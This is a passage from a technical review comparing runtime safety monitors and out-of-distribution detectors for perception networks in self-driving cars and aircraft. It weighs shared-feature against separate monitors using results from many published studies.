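The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about coverage. It pools errors on familiar images with errors on OOD images, and the OOD images supply most of the errors in many scenarios. The monitors with adjustable thresholds also used the threshold that best balanced catching errors against avoiding false alarms. Finding that threshold requires labelled failures, which developers may not have.

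Guérin and colleagues also found a simple improvement, which is to build the monitor's summary without the training images that the network gets wrong. Developers usually include these images, although there are few of them. One of the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. The features of misclassified images tend to lie far from the rest of their class, so a box that contains them is much too large. Leaving them out raised a simplified box monitor's average coverage from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 0.68.

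Rankings of detection methods are unstable even when OOD detection is the only goal. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested 16 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The Mahalanobis distance beat softmax on 14 of them. When the networks were trained on a tenth of the data, it did so on only seven.

### Confusing mistakes with unfamiliar images

When a network misclassifies a familiar image, its monitor can give that image much the same score as an OOD image. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) measured how often this happens in networks trained on imperfect labels, such as those from hurried annotators. They trained three network designs on 22 sets of labels, some clean and some with 9% to 40% of the labels wrong. They trained each combination three times and saved two versions each time, which gave them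 396 classifiers on which to test 20 OOD detectors.

For each detector, they computed one AUROC for telling correctly classified familiar images from OOD images, and another for telling misclassified ones from OOD images. For softmax, the median AUROC for misclassified images was about 0.5, the same as guessing, however accurate the classifier was. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 0.6 for these images, and all four used features. They were the Mahalanobis distance, a version of it that reads several layers, ViM, and GRAM, which checks whether features in each layer vary together as they did in training.

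This helps to explain why accurate classifiers often seem to come with good OOD detectors. Let *a* be the classifier's accuracy on familiar images. The usual AUROC is then a weighted average,

AUROC = *a* × AUROC<sub>right</sub> + (1 − *a*) × AUROC<sub>wrong</sub>

where the two terms compare OOD images with the familiar images that the network classified correctly and incorrectly. Suppose that the first is 0.92 and the second 0.50. A classifier with 60% accuracy has an overall AUROC of 0.75, and one with 95% accuracy has 0.90. The monitor is no better at either comparison, but it has fewer of the hard cases to deal with.

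A car's monitor does not usually need to distinguish familiar frames that the network misclassifies from unfamiliar ones, because it should reject both. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 frames, 900 are familiar and correctly classified, 50 are familiar and misclassified, and 50 are unfamiliar and also misclassified. A monitor that raises an alarm on 45 of the correctly classified frames and on 40 frames in each of the other groups catches 80 of the 100 errors, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. An OOD benchmark would also count the 40 alarms on familiar, misclassified frames as false alarms, and report a rate of 85 out of 950, or 9%.

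*Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the failures of every OOD detector tested were concentrated on familiar images that the network had misclassified. When a detector failed by raising an alarm on one of these images, a safety engineer would count the alarm as a success because the network had made an error.

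An AUROC of 0.5 between the two groups isn't necessarily good, though, because a monitor can have that score whether it catches most of both groups or misses most of both. Telling the groups apart also matters if the system responds differently to each, for instance by slowing down when the label is uncertain and stopping when the object is unknown. To find out whether a monitor catches ordinary errors, researchers have to compare the network's right and wrong outputs.

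### Good OOD detectors that cannot find errors

*One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that comparison for 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The study tested 21 monitors on eight OOD collections. The table shows average AUROCs for three of the monitors.

| Monitor | Right against wrong outputs on familiar images | Right outputs against OOD images | Wrong outputs on familiar images against OOD images |
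|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The monitors differ in how well they find the network's errors on familiar images, although they are almost equally good by the measure in the middle column. Softmax is fairly good at finding these errors, nearest neighbours is poor, and GRAM does no better than raising alarms at random. GRAM nevertheless had the second-best average rank of the 21 monitors for OOD detection, while softmax ranked much lower.

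AUROC does not give the share of errors caught at a particular threshold, but it can be roughly converted to one by assuming that the scores for right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, softmax would then catch about 42% of the errors, nearest neighbours 12% and GRAM 5%. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24 of every 100 ImageNet photographs, and of those 24 errors softmax would miss about 14 and GRAM about 23.

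The difference probably comes from what each monitor measures. When a network confuses two familiar classes, their logits are often close together, which lowers the largest softmax probability. The image's features may still vary together in the usual way, so GRAM has nothing unusual to detect. Some of softmax's success may also be specific to ImageNet, where an answer counted as wrong sometimes names another object in the photograph.

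The pattern extends beyond ImageNet. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranks 22 scores on four collections of small images, testing detection of misclassified familiar images separately from OOD detection. For misclassified images, scores based on the output probabilities, including softmax, did best on both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. For OOD images, the best scores depended on the network and on how unfamiliar the images were. On the convolutional network, energy and the largest logit did best when the images resembled the training data, but scores based on feature geometry overtook them as the images became less similar.

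Sharing features does not by itself make a monitor miss the network's errors. Softmax uses only the network's output, yet it is among the best methods for catching ordinary mistakes. Monitors that come closest to describing only the image often miss these mistakes.

### Retraining a shared backbone

Developers usually retrain a backbone to make the primary network more accurate. Earlier studies suggested that this would improve the monitor too. Two groups, led by Sagar Vaze and Ido Galil, compared many pretrained networks and found that the more accurate ones were also better at OOD detection. But they used only a few monitors, mainly softmax and other simple baselines, and their networks differed in design and size as well as accuracy.

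*One Model, Many Behaviors* removed those differences by varying only the training method. OOD detection rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Over all 56 networks it was 0.04, which could have led the researchers to conclude that accuracy had no effect.

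Most of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which makes a network resist deliberate attacks but lowers its accuracy. The rise may therefore have more to do with that training than with accuracy. The correlation of −0.08 is very weak, so the safer conclusion is that extra accuracy beyond the standard level does not reliably improve OOD detection.

The size of the fall also varied widely between monitors, from negligible for GRAM to steep for ReAct. About 21% of the variation in AUROC came from the interaction between monitor and network, far more than from the choice of either one alone. Many monitors performed at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50, probably because researchers had developed them on it.

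*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) compares two versions of ResNet-50 from torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks. The newer version is 4% more accurate on ImageNet, but its average AUROC for OOD detection is 12% lower. The researchers traced this drop to its cause by training smaller networks with one of the newer version's techniques at a time.

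Two techniques were mainly responsible. Label smoothing trains the network to give slightly less than full probability to the correct class. Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels. Both make the largest logit smaller. An equal drop for every image would be harmless, but the logits of familiar images fell by a larger proportion than those of unfamiliar ones. If a familiar image's largest logit falls by 40%, from 10 to 6, and an unfamiliar image's falls by 10%, from 7 to 6.3, the unfamiliar image looks more familiar.

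A nearest-neighbour monitor on the same networks lost at most about one point of AUROC, so most of the damage was in the last layer. Xiong and colleagues could therefore repair much of it by retraining only that layer without the two techniques. This lets developers keep a new backbone, but it changes the primary network's outputs, so they would have to retest those as well.

These experiments measured OOD detection, and the share of ordinary errors a monitor catches may not change in the same way. But Xiong and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which label smoothing and mixup also made a network's errors on familiar images harder to detect. Suppose retraining cuts a network's error rate from 24% to 20%, and the monitor caught 42% of errors before retraining. If it now catches less than about 30%, more errors will go undetected than before.

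Recalibrating the threshold cannot solve this problem, because it restores the chosen alarm rate on familiar images but does not change how the monitor ranks right and wrong outputs. As with the simulated car, developers have to measure coverage again, and they may need a different monitor.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which OOD monitors would suit a new network by measuring its neural collapse, without using any OOD images. Their predictions transferred well from one small convolutional design to another, but on 47 ImageNet networks their shortlists of monitors did no better than random shortlists of the same length.

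### Objects that never get a box

All the results so far concern classifiers, which give an answer for every image. An object detector can also miss an object and output nothing for it. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) divides a typical detector's work into four consecutive steps and notes that a failure at any step can lose the object. A monitor that scores predicted boxes runs only after all four steps have succeeded.

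The standard tests do not penalise this kind of failure. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, examined the benchmark that most studies of OOD detection for object detectors use. It tests whether a monitor rejects the boxes a detector draws on photographs of unfamiliar objects. A detector trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the photographs from one collection and 45% of those from another. The AUROC excludes those photographs, so the published figures for the first collection cover only about two-fifths of it.

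A detector is trained to treat everything outside its list of classes as background, so ignoring an unfamiliar object is consistent with its training. The car still has to avoid that object. The photographs come with labels for unfamiliar objects, but the benchmark does not use them. Montoya and colleagues used such labels to measure how many unfamiliar objects the system found, ignored or mistook for something familiar. Detectors more often drew boxes around objects that resembled familiar classes, but also more often gave them a familiar label. They more often ignored very different objects, so a monitor that scores boxes has the least opportunity to act on those.

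### Mislabelled benchmarks

The same benchmark wrongly assumes that its "unfamiliar" photographs contain no familiar objects. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that about 13% of the objects detected in these photographs belonged to classes the detector knew. If a detector correctly finds a car in an "unfamiliar" photograph and the monitor correctly accepts it, the benchmark counts an error. A perfect monitor would therefore appear to accept about 13% of unfamiliar objects. Montoya and colleagues independently found the same fault, including many unlabelled people in the photographs.

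The familiar photographs contain errors of the opposite kind, such as unlabelled camels and penguins, which affect the monitor's threshold. Suppose developers allow alarms on 50 of 1,000 boxes from familiar photographs, and 20 of those 1,000 boxes contain unfamiliar animals that the monitor rightly rejects. Those 20 alarms count toward the 50, so the developers have to choose a looser threshold, and the monitor then accepts more unfamiliar objects in service.

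Wu and colleagues conclude that earlier monitors were better than their published results suggest. That is probably true for the boxes the monitors scored, but the conclusion doesn't cover objects without boxes. The earlier comparison of box-scoring methods paired the same image datasets, so its figures may contain similar errors.

Wu and colleagues also tried to prevent false detections instead of filtering them afterwards. They made training images that contain no familiar objects but share general features with them, and trained detectors to treat these images as background. This cut false detections on unfamiliar images by 91% for a YOLO detector trained on driving scenes, and by 82% and 91% for detectors of two other designs.

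The benefit is less clear for a self-driving vehicle. If the detector mislabels a fallen tree as a car, the vehicle can still brake for it, and the monitor can check the detection. After the extra training, the detector is more likely to report nothing there, which leaves the system with no detection to brake for or check unless another component looks for obstacles of any kind.

### Alarms for missed objects

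To catch a missed object, a monitor has to use something other than the detector's list of boxes. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) describes an early attempt to do this for traffic signs. When the detector missed a sign, some areas of its internal feature maps usually still responded strongly, and one of those areas often matched the sign's position. The researchers trained a second classifier to check for signs in strongly responding areas where the detector had reported nothing. When such an area matches a missed sign, the backbone has kept the evidence and a later step has failed to use it, as with the tyre's texture in the toy example.

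Simply measuring how unusual the features are works much less well. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* counts an image as a failure if a YOLO detector misses any person in it. On its own, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. The researchers then added a monitor, set its false-alarm rate to 5%, and counted only the people in the images it accepted. With GRAM, nearest neighbours or ViM on the detector's features, the figure rose to between 65.1% and 65.5%. Random alarms would have left it at about 64.3%, so these monitors were contributing very little. (Training a monitor on examples of failure, and giving it a second network's features as well, raised the figure to 84.5%.)

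*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested how much a monitor can learn about missed objects from the detector's features alone. The detector finds road users in LiDAR scans instead of camera images. A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. This happened in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or about 15%.

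The monitor reads the feature maps at two stages of the backbone. For each map it computes five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network combines these numbers over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds and estimates the probability that the detector has missed an object. The researchers trained this network on other drives, where they knew which objects the detector had missed.

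The monitor's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 when it was given only one frame. A nearest-neighbour monitor that compared features with those of failure-free frames reached 0.617. Using the detector's highest confidence score to predict failures was worse than guessing, at 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to get a high score.

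An AUROC of 0.704 is still too low for an alarm that stops a car. The first two columns below come from the study, and the third is calculated from its frame counts.

| Share of failures caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

To catch 95% of the failures, the monitor has to reject nearly 80% of all frames. At that setting, only 18% of its alarms are correct, compared with 15% for alarms raised at random. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as one source of evidence among several.

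The choice of layers mattered more than the number of layers. The monitor worked best with the early and middle stages of the backbone. A later stage gave an AUROC of only 0.637 by itself, and adding it to the other two lowered their score from 0.704 to 0.692. This is consistent with the detector gradually discarding traces of objects it will not report. But the later stage also summarises the scene differently, and the study tested only one detector, so other explanations are possible.

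It is also unclear what the monitor has learned to recognise. It might respond to traces of a pedestrian the detector missed, or it might have learned that crowded scenes are risky. The same version of the monitor was about as good at predicting whether the detector would miss something half a second later (0.697) as at judging the current frame (0.692). This fits either explanation, because most scenes change little in half a second. None of the study's baselines counts the objects the detector has reported. If such a count did nearly as well, developers could get much of the same warning without reading the backbone.

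## Does a monitor that uses other features catch more errors?

A separate monitor uses its own features or simple measurements of the image, so it can respond to evidence that the primary network's backbone has discarded. However, it has no direct record of how the network processed the image.

Information theory settles only part of the question of which matters more. Let *E* be 1 if the primary network is wrong on an image *X* and 0 if it is right. The mutual information *I*(*E*; *Z*) is the amount by which knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *E*. The backbone computes its features *φ*(*X*) from the image alone, so

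*I*(*E*; *φ*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*E*; *X*)

The image therefore contains at least as much information about the network's errors as the features do. In principle, a separate monitor could match any shared-feature monitor, for example by containing a copy of the primary network. In practice, it has to learn from examples which images this network gets wrong, and examples may be scarce. Giving a monitor both sets of features never reduces the available information, but it can make it harder to learn from only a few errors.

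Only experiments can show how much a monitor gains or loses in practice from using other features, and few change only the features. Most also change the formula, the training data or the supply of labelled failures.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

In early comparisons, monitors that used the primary network's features performed better. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) tested six OOD detectors alongside a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Four used the classifier. The other two, an autoencoder and Deep-SVDD, had their own networks. Deep-SVDD draws a sphere around the training images in its feature space and flags anything outside it.

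The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that five of the detectors wrongly accepted, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. ODIN is a refined softmax score, and outlier exposure is the training method described earlier.

| Detector | Features | VOC12 photographs | ImageNet photographs | Random internet photographs | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Classifier's | 17.8% | 24.7% | 30.3% | 28.2% |
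| Mahalanobis | Classifier's | 10.8% | 7.3% | 76.5% | 8.9% |
| Outlier exposure | Classifier's | 23.4% | 31.1% | 24.6% | 18.5% |
| Autoencoder | Its own | 56.1% | 53.5% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Deep-SVDD | Its own | 51.6% | 58.6% | 97.9% | 59.8% |

The separate detectors did much worse on photographs, although the autoencoder rejected every digit. But the researchers had used examples of unfamiliar images to train or calibrate all four detectors that used the classifier. They used none for the two separate detectors, so the gap does not measure the value of the classifier's features alone.

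The advantage also disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier to resist deliberate attacks. On the VOC12 photographs, the Mahalanobis detector's rate of wrong acceptances rose from 10.8% to 63.5%, and ODIN's rose from 17.8% to 65.3%. All four detectors that used the classifier then did worse than the autoencoder, whose rate stayed at 56.1% because it does not use the classifier. Retraining the primary network does not change a separate monitor's alarms, but it can change the monitor's coverage, as the simulated car showed.

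Separating the monitor from the network gave little protection against an attacker who knew the whole system. Song and colleagues altered unfamiliar images to fool both the classifier and the detector. The autoencoder then accepted 88% of the altered VOC12 photographs, and the Mahalanobis detector accepted 95%.

Separate monitors have improved since then because developers can now use features from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on street scenes. Their primary network performed semantic segmentation, labelling every pixel as road, car, person and so on. It was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, and the monitors had to tell ordinary Cityscapes images from unfamiliar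 ones.

The separate monitors fitted a normalising flow to the features of the Cityscapes training images. A flow is a reversible network that maps features onto a bell-shaped distribution, so it can calculate how probable a new image's features are. The features came from CLIP, from Grounding DINO (a detector that finds objects described in words) or from ordinary networks trained on ImageNet. GradNorm, one of the shared-feature monitors, uses gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to small changes in its weights.

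| Monitor | Source of features | Real objects on the road | Artificially inserted objects | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Primary network | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | Primary network | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm | Primary network | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Flow | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Flow | ResNet-50, CLIP | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
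| Flow | Swin, ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Flow | Swin, Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The figures are AUROCs. Grounding DINO's features gave the best result in every column, and the gap was widest for inserted objects, where no monitor on the primary network did much better than guessing. Results were more mixed with a ResNet-50, the same backbone design as the primary network's. GradNorm beat both ResNet-50 flows on fog and rain.

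The comparison also lacks a flow fitted to the segmentation network's own features, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the formula. The formula can matter a great deal. On inserted objects, Grounding DINO's features gave an AUROC of 0.99 with a flow, 0.76 with a mixture of Gaussians and 0.60 with a simple measure of similarity to the training images. The formula may also explain Energy's poor results. Researchers designed that score for a network that gives one answer per image, but a segmentation network labels many pixels, and a small object on the road affects only a few of them.

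Foundation models have weaknesses of their own. With thresholds set as before, even the best version of DINOv2 accepted 83% of images with light artificial fog and 54% of those with thicker fog. Grounding DINO with a flow rejected every image with artificial raindrops on the lens but accepted about 35% of photographs taken in real rain. Whether either weakness matters depends on how well the primary network performs in light fog and real rain, which these figures do not measure.

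### Does the foundation model find the errors?

Keser and colleagues also tested whether their best monitor could pick out images that the primary network handles badly. They ran three segmentation networks, trained on German street images from Cityscapes, on photographs from Indian roads. The monitor, which used Grounding DINO's features and a flow, ranked the Indian images by how probable they would be among the German ones. The researchers then discarded the least probable images and measured segmentation quality on the rest using mean intersection over union, which compares the predicted and true areas of each class and averages over the classes.

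| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Quality rose at every step for all three networks, even though the monitor used no information about any of them. This is evidence that unfamiliarity, measured with Grounding DINO's features, is related to errors. But the relationship is fairly weak. Discarding a quarter of the images improved quality by about one percentage point, and discarding three-quarters improved it by four to six.

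Even this ranking would have been useless with a normal alarm threshold. In another test, Keser and colleagues set the same monitor to accept 95% of German images, and it accepted almost none of the Indian ones. A car with that monitor would reject nearly every frame in India, including those its network could segment well enough to drive on. The filtering test also did not include a shared-feature monitor, so it cannot show which kind of feature is better at finding errors.

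### Two monitors on the same runways

Dario and colleagues do make that comparison in their runway study. Their image-statistics monitor, described earlier, learned the usual range of brightness, saturation, entropy and edges from the training images. Their shared-feature monitor was a box monitor that used the logits of each runway the detector reported. They fitted it only to correct detections.

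The researchers ran both monitors on 2,212 ordinary synthetic images of 79 runways, then on copies with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The table shows coverage and false-alarm rates, calculated from the study's safety gains and availability costs, for the ordinary images and six of the fifteen corrupted sets.

| Images | Detector's error rate | Coverage, image statistics | False alarms, image statistics | Coverage, logits | False alarms, logits |
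|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Slight defocus | 24.6% | 30% | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Heavy brightening | 60.5% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Heavy defocus | 61.6% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

On ordinary images, each monitor caught about a fifth of the errors, but the logit monitor did so with fewer than half as many false alarms. The image-statistics monitor was hardly better than chance, since it rejected 19% of all images, and random alarms at that rate would have caught 19% of the errors.

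Under heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images and right on 18.4%. The logit monitor rejected wrong outputs on 4.7% of all images and correct outputs on 8.5%. Because the detector was right much less often than it was wrong, this means a correct output was about eight times as likely to be rejected as a wrong one. The detector was wrong on 89% of the images the monitor accepted, compared with 82% without any monitor, so following the monitor would have made the accepted outputs less reliable.

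Missed runways may explain this failure. If the detector reports no runway, the monitor has no logits to check and presumably raises no alarm. Noise could also distort the logits of the runways that the detector still finds, which would cause false alarms on correct detections. This explanation fits the results, but it is an inference, because the study does not separate missed runways from badly placed boxes. It suggests that the weakness comes from the monitor's dependence on reported objects. A monitor that read the backbone's features over the whole image would have had input in every frame.

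The contrast was smaller for most other corruptions. As the images became brighter, the logit monitor's coverage rose from 20% to 34%. In heavy fog, it caught 27% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 13%, so it was still more likely to flag a wrong output than a correct one. With slight or medium frosted blur, the two monitors caught about the same share of errors, and neither was very useful.

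The image-statistics monitor caught every error in heavy noise because it rejected every image. Under every corruption, it raised alarms about equally often on right and wrong outputs, so it can detect corruption but not which outputs are wrong. Detecting corruption is still useful when the corruption makes errors much more likely.

The value of the image-statistics monitor depends on how often the aircraft encounters heavy noise. If 10% of frames had heavy noise and the rest were ordinary, the image-statistics monitor would catch 45% of all errors and the logit monitor 15%. If only 1% had heavy noise, they would catch 23% and 19%, and the logit monitor would probably be the better choice because of its lower false-alarm rate.

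Dario and colleagues recommend using both monitors and rejecting an image if either raises an alarm. On ordinary images, the combination raised the safety gain to 0.071, nearly the sum of the two separate gains, which they take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. But adding random alarms on 19% of images to the logit monitor's alarms would have given about the same gain, so on ordinary images the second monitor added no more than random alarms would. The case for combining them therefore depends on the corrupted images, where one monitor detects conditions in which the other fails.

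### What a monitor can ignore when it learns without labels

Many separate monitors learn from unlabeled images. This saves money on labeling and doesn't limit the monitor to the primary network's classes, but the training may not teach the monitor to represent the details that matter for the primary network's task.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call this problem "label blindness" and prove that it must occur under certain conditions. Suppose an image *X* consists of two statistically independent parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A network learns features *Z* by solving a substitute task *Y*₁, such as working out how far someone has rotated the image, whose answer depends only on *X*₁. The label that matters, *Y*₂, depends only on *X*₂. Training minimises

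*I*(*X*; *Z*) − *β* *I*(*Z*; *Y*₁)

The first term penalises features that store a lot of information about the image, and the second rewards information about the substitute task, with the constant *β* setting the balance. Storing anything about *X*₂ increases the penalty without earning any reward. The best features that still solve the substitute task therefore satisfy

*I*(*X*₂; *Z*) = 0 and *I*(*Y*₂; *Z*) = 0

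No formula applied to these features can distinguish images with familiar labels from images with new ones. Choosing different training images does not help if the choice depends only on the labels. Because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, selecting images by *X*₂ leaves the distribution of *X*₁ unchanged.

For example, a monitor might learn to tell whether a street scene is upside down. It can do this from the sky and the road alone, so its features need not record whether a traffic light is red or green. If they don't, the monitor can't detect when the primary network mistakes red for green. Feature collapse has a similar cause, except that the labels determine which information the primary network's features keep.

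Exact independence is rare in real images, so Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality to extend the argument to features that contain a little information about the label. For a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally common, the inequality becomes

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) ≥ 1 − *I*(*Z*; *Y*)

where *p* is the probability of answering wrongly. With no information, *p* is 0.5. With 0.1 bits, it is still at least 0.32, so a small amount of relevant information does not make a reliable monitor.

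Ordinary benchmarks can hide the problem because their unfamiliar images usually differ from the familiar ones in many ways. The researchers designed a harder test, called adjacent OOD detection, in which familiar and unfamiliar images come from the same collection. They held out from training a random quarter of the classes in three collections: faces with seven expressions, 196 models of car and 101 kinds of food. A monitor might have to notice a new expression on a face much like those in training.

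| Monitor | Labels used to learn features? | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on a classifier | Yes | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Mahalanobis on SimCLR features | No | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Nearest neighbours on rotation features | No | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | No | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, best of three scores for each collection | Captions | 58.7% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

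SimCLR trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. The diffusion model fills in hidden squares of the image, and the monitor measures how much the result differs from the original. On the faces and cars, the monitors that used no labels all had AUROCs close to 50%, which is what random guessing would give.

CLIPN, a variant of CLIP, did best on cars and food but poorly on faces. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute this to its pretraining captions, which often included a car's make and model, while some pictures captioned "angry" showed a fist instead of a face. A large and varied training set helps only if it covers the distinctions the task needs.

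The experiment supports the warning drawn from the theorem, but the theorem relies on strong assumptions about how completely networks discard unneeded information. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SimCLR's features worked reasonably well even when the held-out classes came from the same collection, probably because those classes look more different from one another. Softmax, the labelled baseline, was not good enough for a safety monitor either. With its threshold set to accept 95% of faces with familiar expressions, it accepted 88% of faces with new expressions.

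The theorem concerns new labels, while a safety monitor has to find the primary network's errors. Applying the theorem to errors is an inference, but the same reasoning applies. If *I*(*E*; *Z*) is close to zero, no calculation on *Z* can reliably find the errors. On ordinary images, the runway monitor that used image statistics raised alarms on 20% of the wrong outputs and 19% of the correct ones, so brightness and edges evidently contained very little information about which runways the detector would miss or misplace.

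Classifier features have the opposite weakness, which Li and colleagues criticised. These features may not show that an object is unfamiliar. A monitor with features from a different kind of training could catch errors on unfamiliar objects but miss other errors that the classifier's own features would reveal.

### Learning from the network's mistakes

A separate monitor can avoid label blindness by learning from the primary network's failures. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built one for a classifier that identified German speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy on clear images. They applied every combination of five haze levels and five blur levels to 4,110 photographs, then measured the classifier's accuracy on each of the 25 degraded sets.

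Fifteen sets had an accuracy of at least 70% and fell in the "normal operation" category. Seven had accuracies between 40% and 70%, which meant the car should lower its top speed, and three had accuracies below 40%, which meant it should stop or hand over control. The researchers trained a second network to predict the category from the image alone, and it was right 92% of the time. Always predicting normal operation would have been right 60% of the time.

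This monitor doesn't use the classifier's features, but its training labels are based on what this classifier can handle. A classifier that handled haze better would have produced different labels and therefore a different monitor. The method avoids shared features without treating every unusual image as dangerous.

But every image in a set gets the same label, even if the classifier is right on 75% of them. The monitor can therefore learn that a certain mixture of haze and blur is risky, but not which signs the classifier will misread. The 92% may also be too high, because the researchers shuffled the degraded images before splitting them into training and test data, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both.

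*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* uses labels for individual images and combines the primary network's features with separate ones. As before, a failure is an image in which the YOLO detector misses a person. The separate features come from DINO, a foundation model that learned from images without labels. One part of the monitor turns YOLO's features into a list of 64 numbers, **u**, drawing on DINO's features as it does so, and another turns DINO's features into a list of the same length, **v**. The monitor then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

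*s* = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

Training on about 58,000 labelled photographs makes *s* high when the detector finds everyone and low when it misses someone. The monitor raises an alarm when *s* falls below 0.843. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, which makes *s* close to zero. The designers would therefore expect an alarm by default if an unfamiliar image scrambled either set of features.

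The table shows the share of people the detector found in the images each monitor accepted. The monitors' thresholds gave a false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary photographs. The researchers used the same thresholds on the shifted images, which included cartoons, sketches, paintings and scenes in bad weather.

| Monitor | Features | Trained on labelled failures? | Ordinary photographs | Shifted images |
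|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | YOLO | No | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM | YOLO | No | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| ViM | DINO | No | 65.2% | 31.7% |
| Learned classifier | DINO | Yes | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| Learned classifier | YOLO and DINO | Yes | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| Learned comparison of directions | YOLO and DINO | Yes | 84.5% | 34.2% |

Of all the comparisons in these studies, the two ViM rows come closest to changing only the features. On ordinary photographs, replacing YOLO's features with DINO's made almost no difference. Training on labelled failures only slightly improved the monitor that used DINO's features alone. The large improvement came when a trained monitor used both YOLO's and DINO's features.

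Comparing directions added only 0.8 percentage points to what a learned classifier achieved with both sets of features. So the main benefit came from combining labelled failures with access to the detector, and the particular formula mattered less.

The main comparisons don't include a monitor trained on labelled failures with YOLO's features alone, so we can't tell how much DINO contributes to the 84.5%. If YOLO's features alone reached 83%, the gain from adding DINO would hardly justify running a second large model. Replacing DINO with CLIP, DINOv2 or SigLIP, which is also trained on images and text, gave results between 84.4% and 84.8%, while the DINO version in that comparison reached 85.1%. The results could be this close because the monitor relies mostly on YOLO's features, or because the four foundation models contain much the same information.

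The combined monitor worked poorly in unfamiliar conditions. According to the paper's results table, the detector found only 34.2% of the people in the shifted images that the monitor accepted, although the paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and shifted images. In bad weather, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, ViM with YOLO's features did better than the combined monitor, at 34.1% compared with 29.5%.

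These percentages also differ from coverage. A photograph of a crowd can contain dozens of missed people, so rejecting a few crowded images may improve the result more than rejecting many images with one missed person each. The study reports an AUROC of 92.9% for separating failures from successes on ordinary photographs, compared with 54.3% for nearest neighbours, which suggests the monitor does more than reject crowds. The study does not tabulate the share of failures caught at the 5% false-alarm rate.

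### The price of access

Like other shared-feature monitors, the combined monitor depends on one version of the detector. The separate monitor for speed signs depends less on the version of its classifier. After an update, it would still work on the same images, but its labels would describe the old classifier until developers measured the new one.

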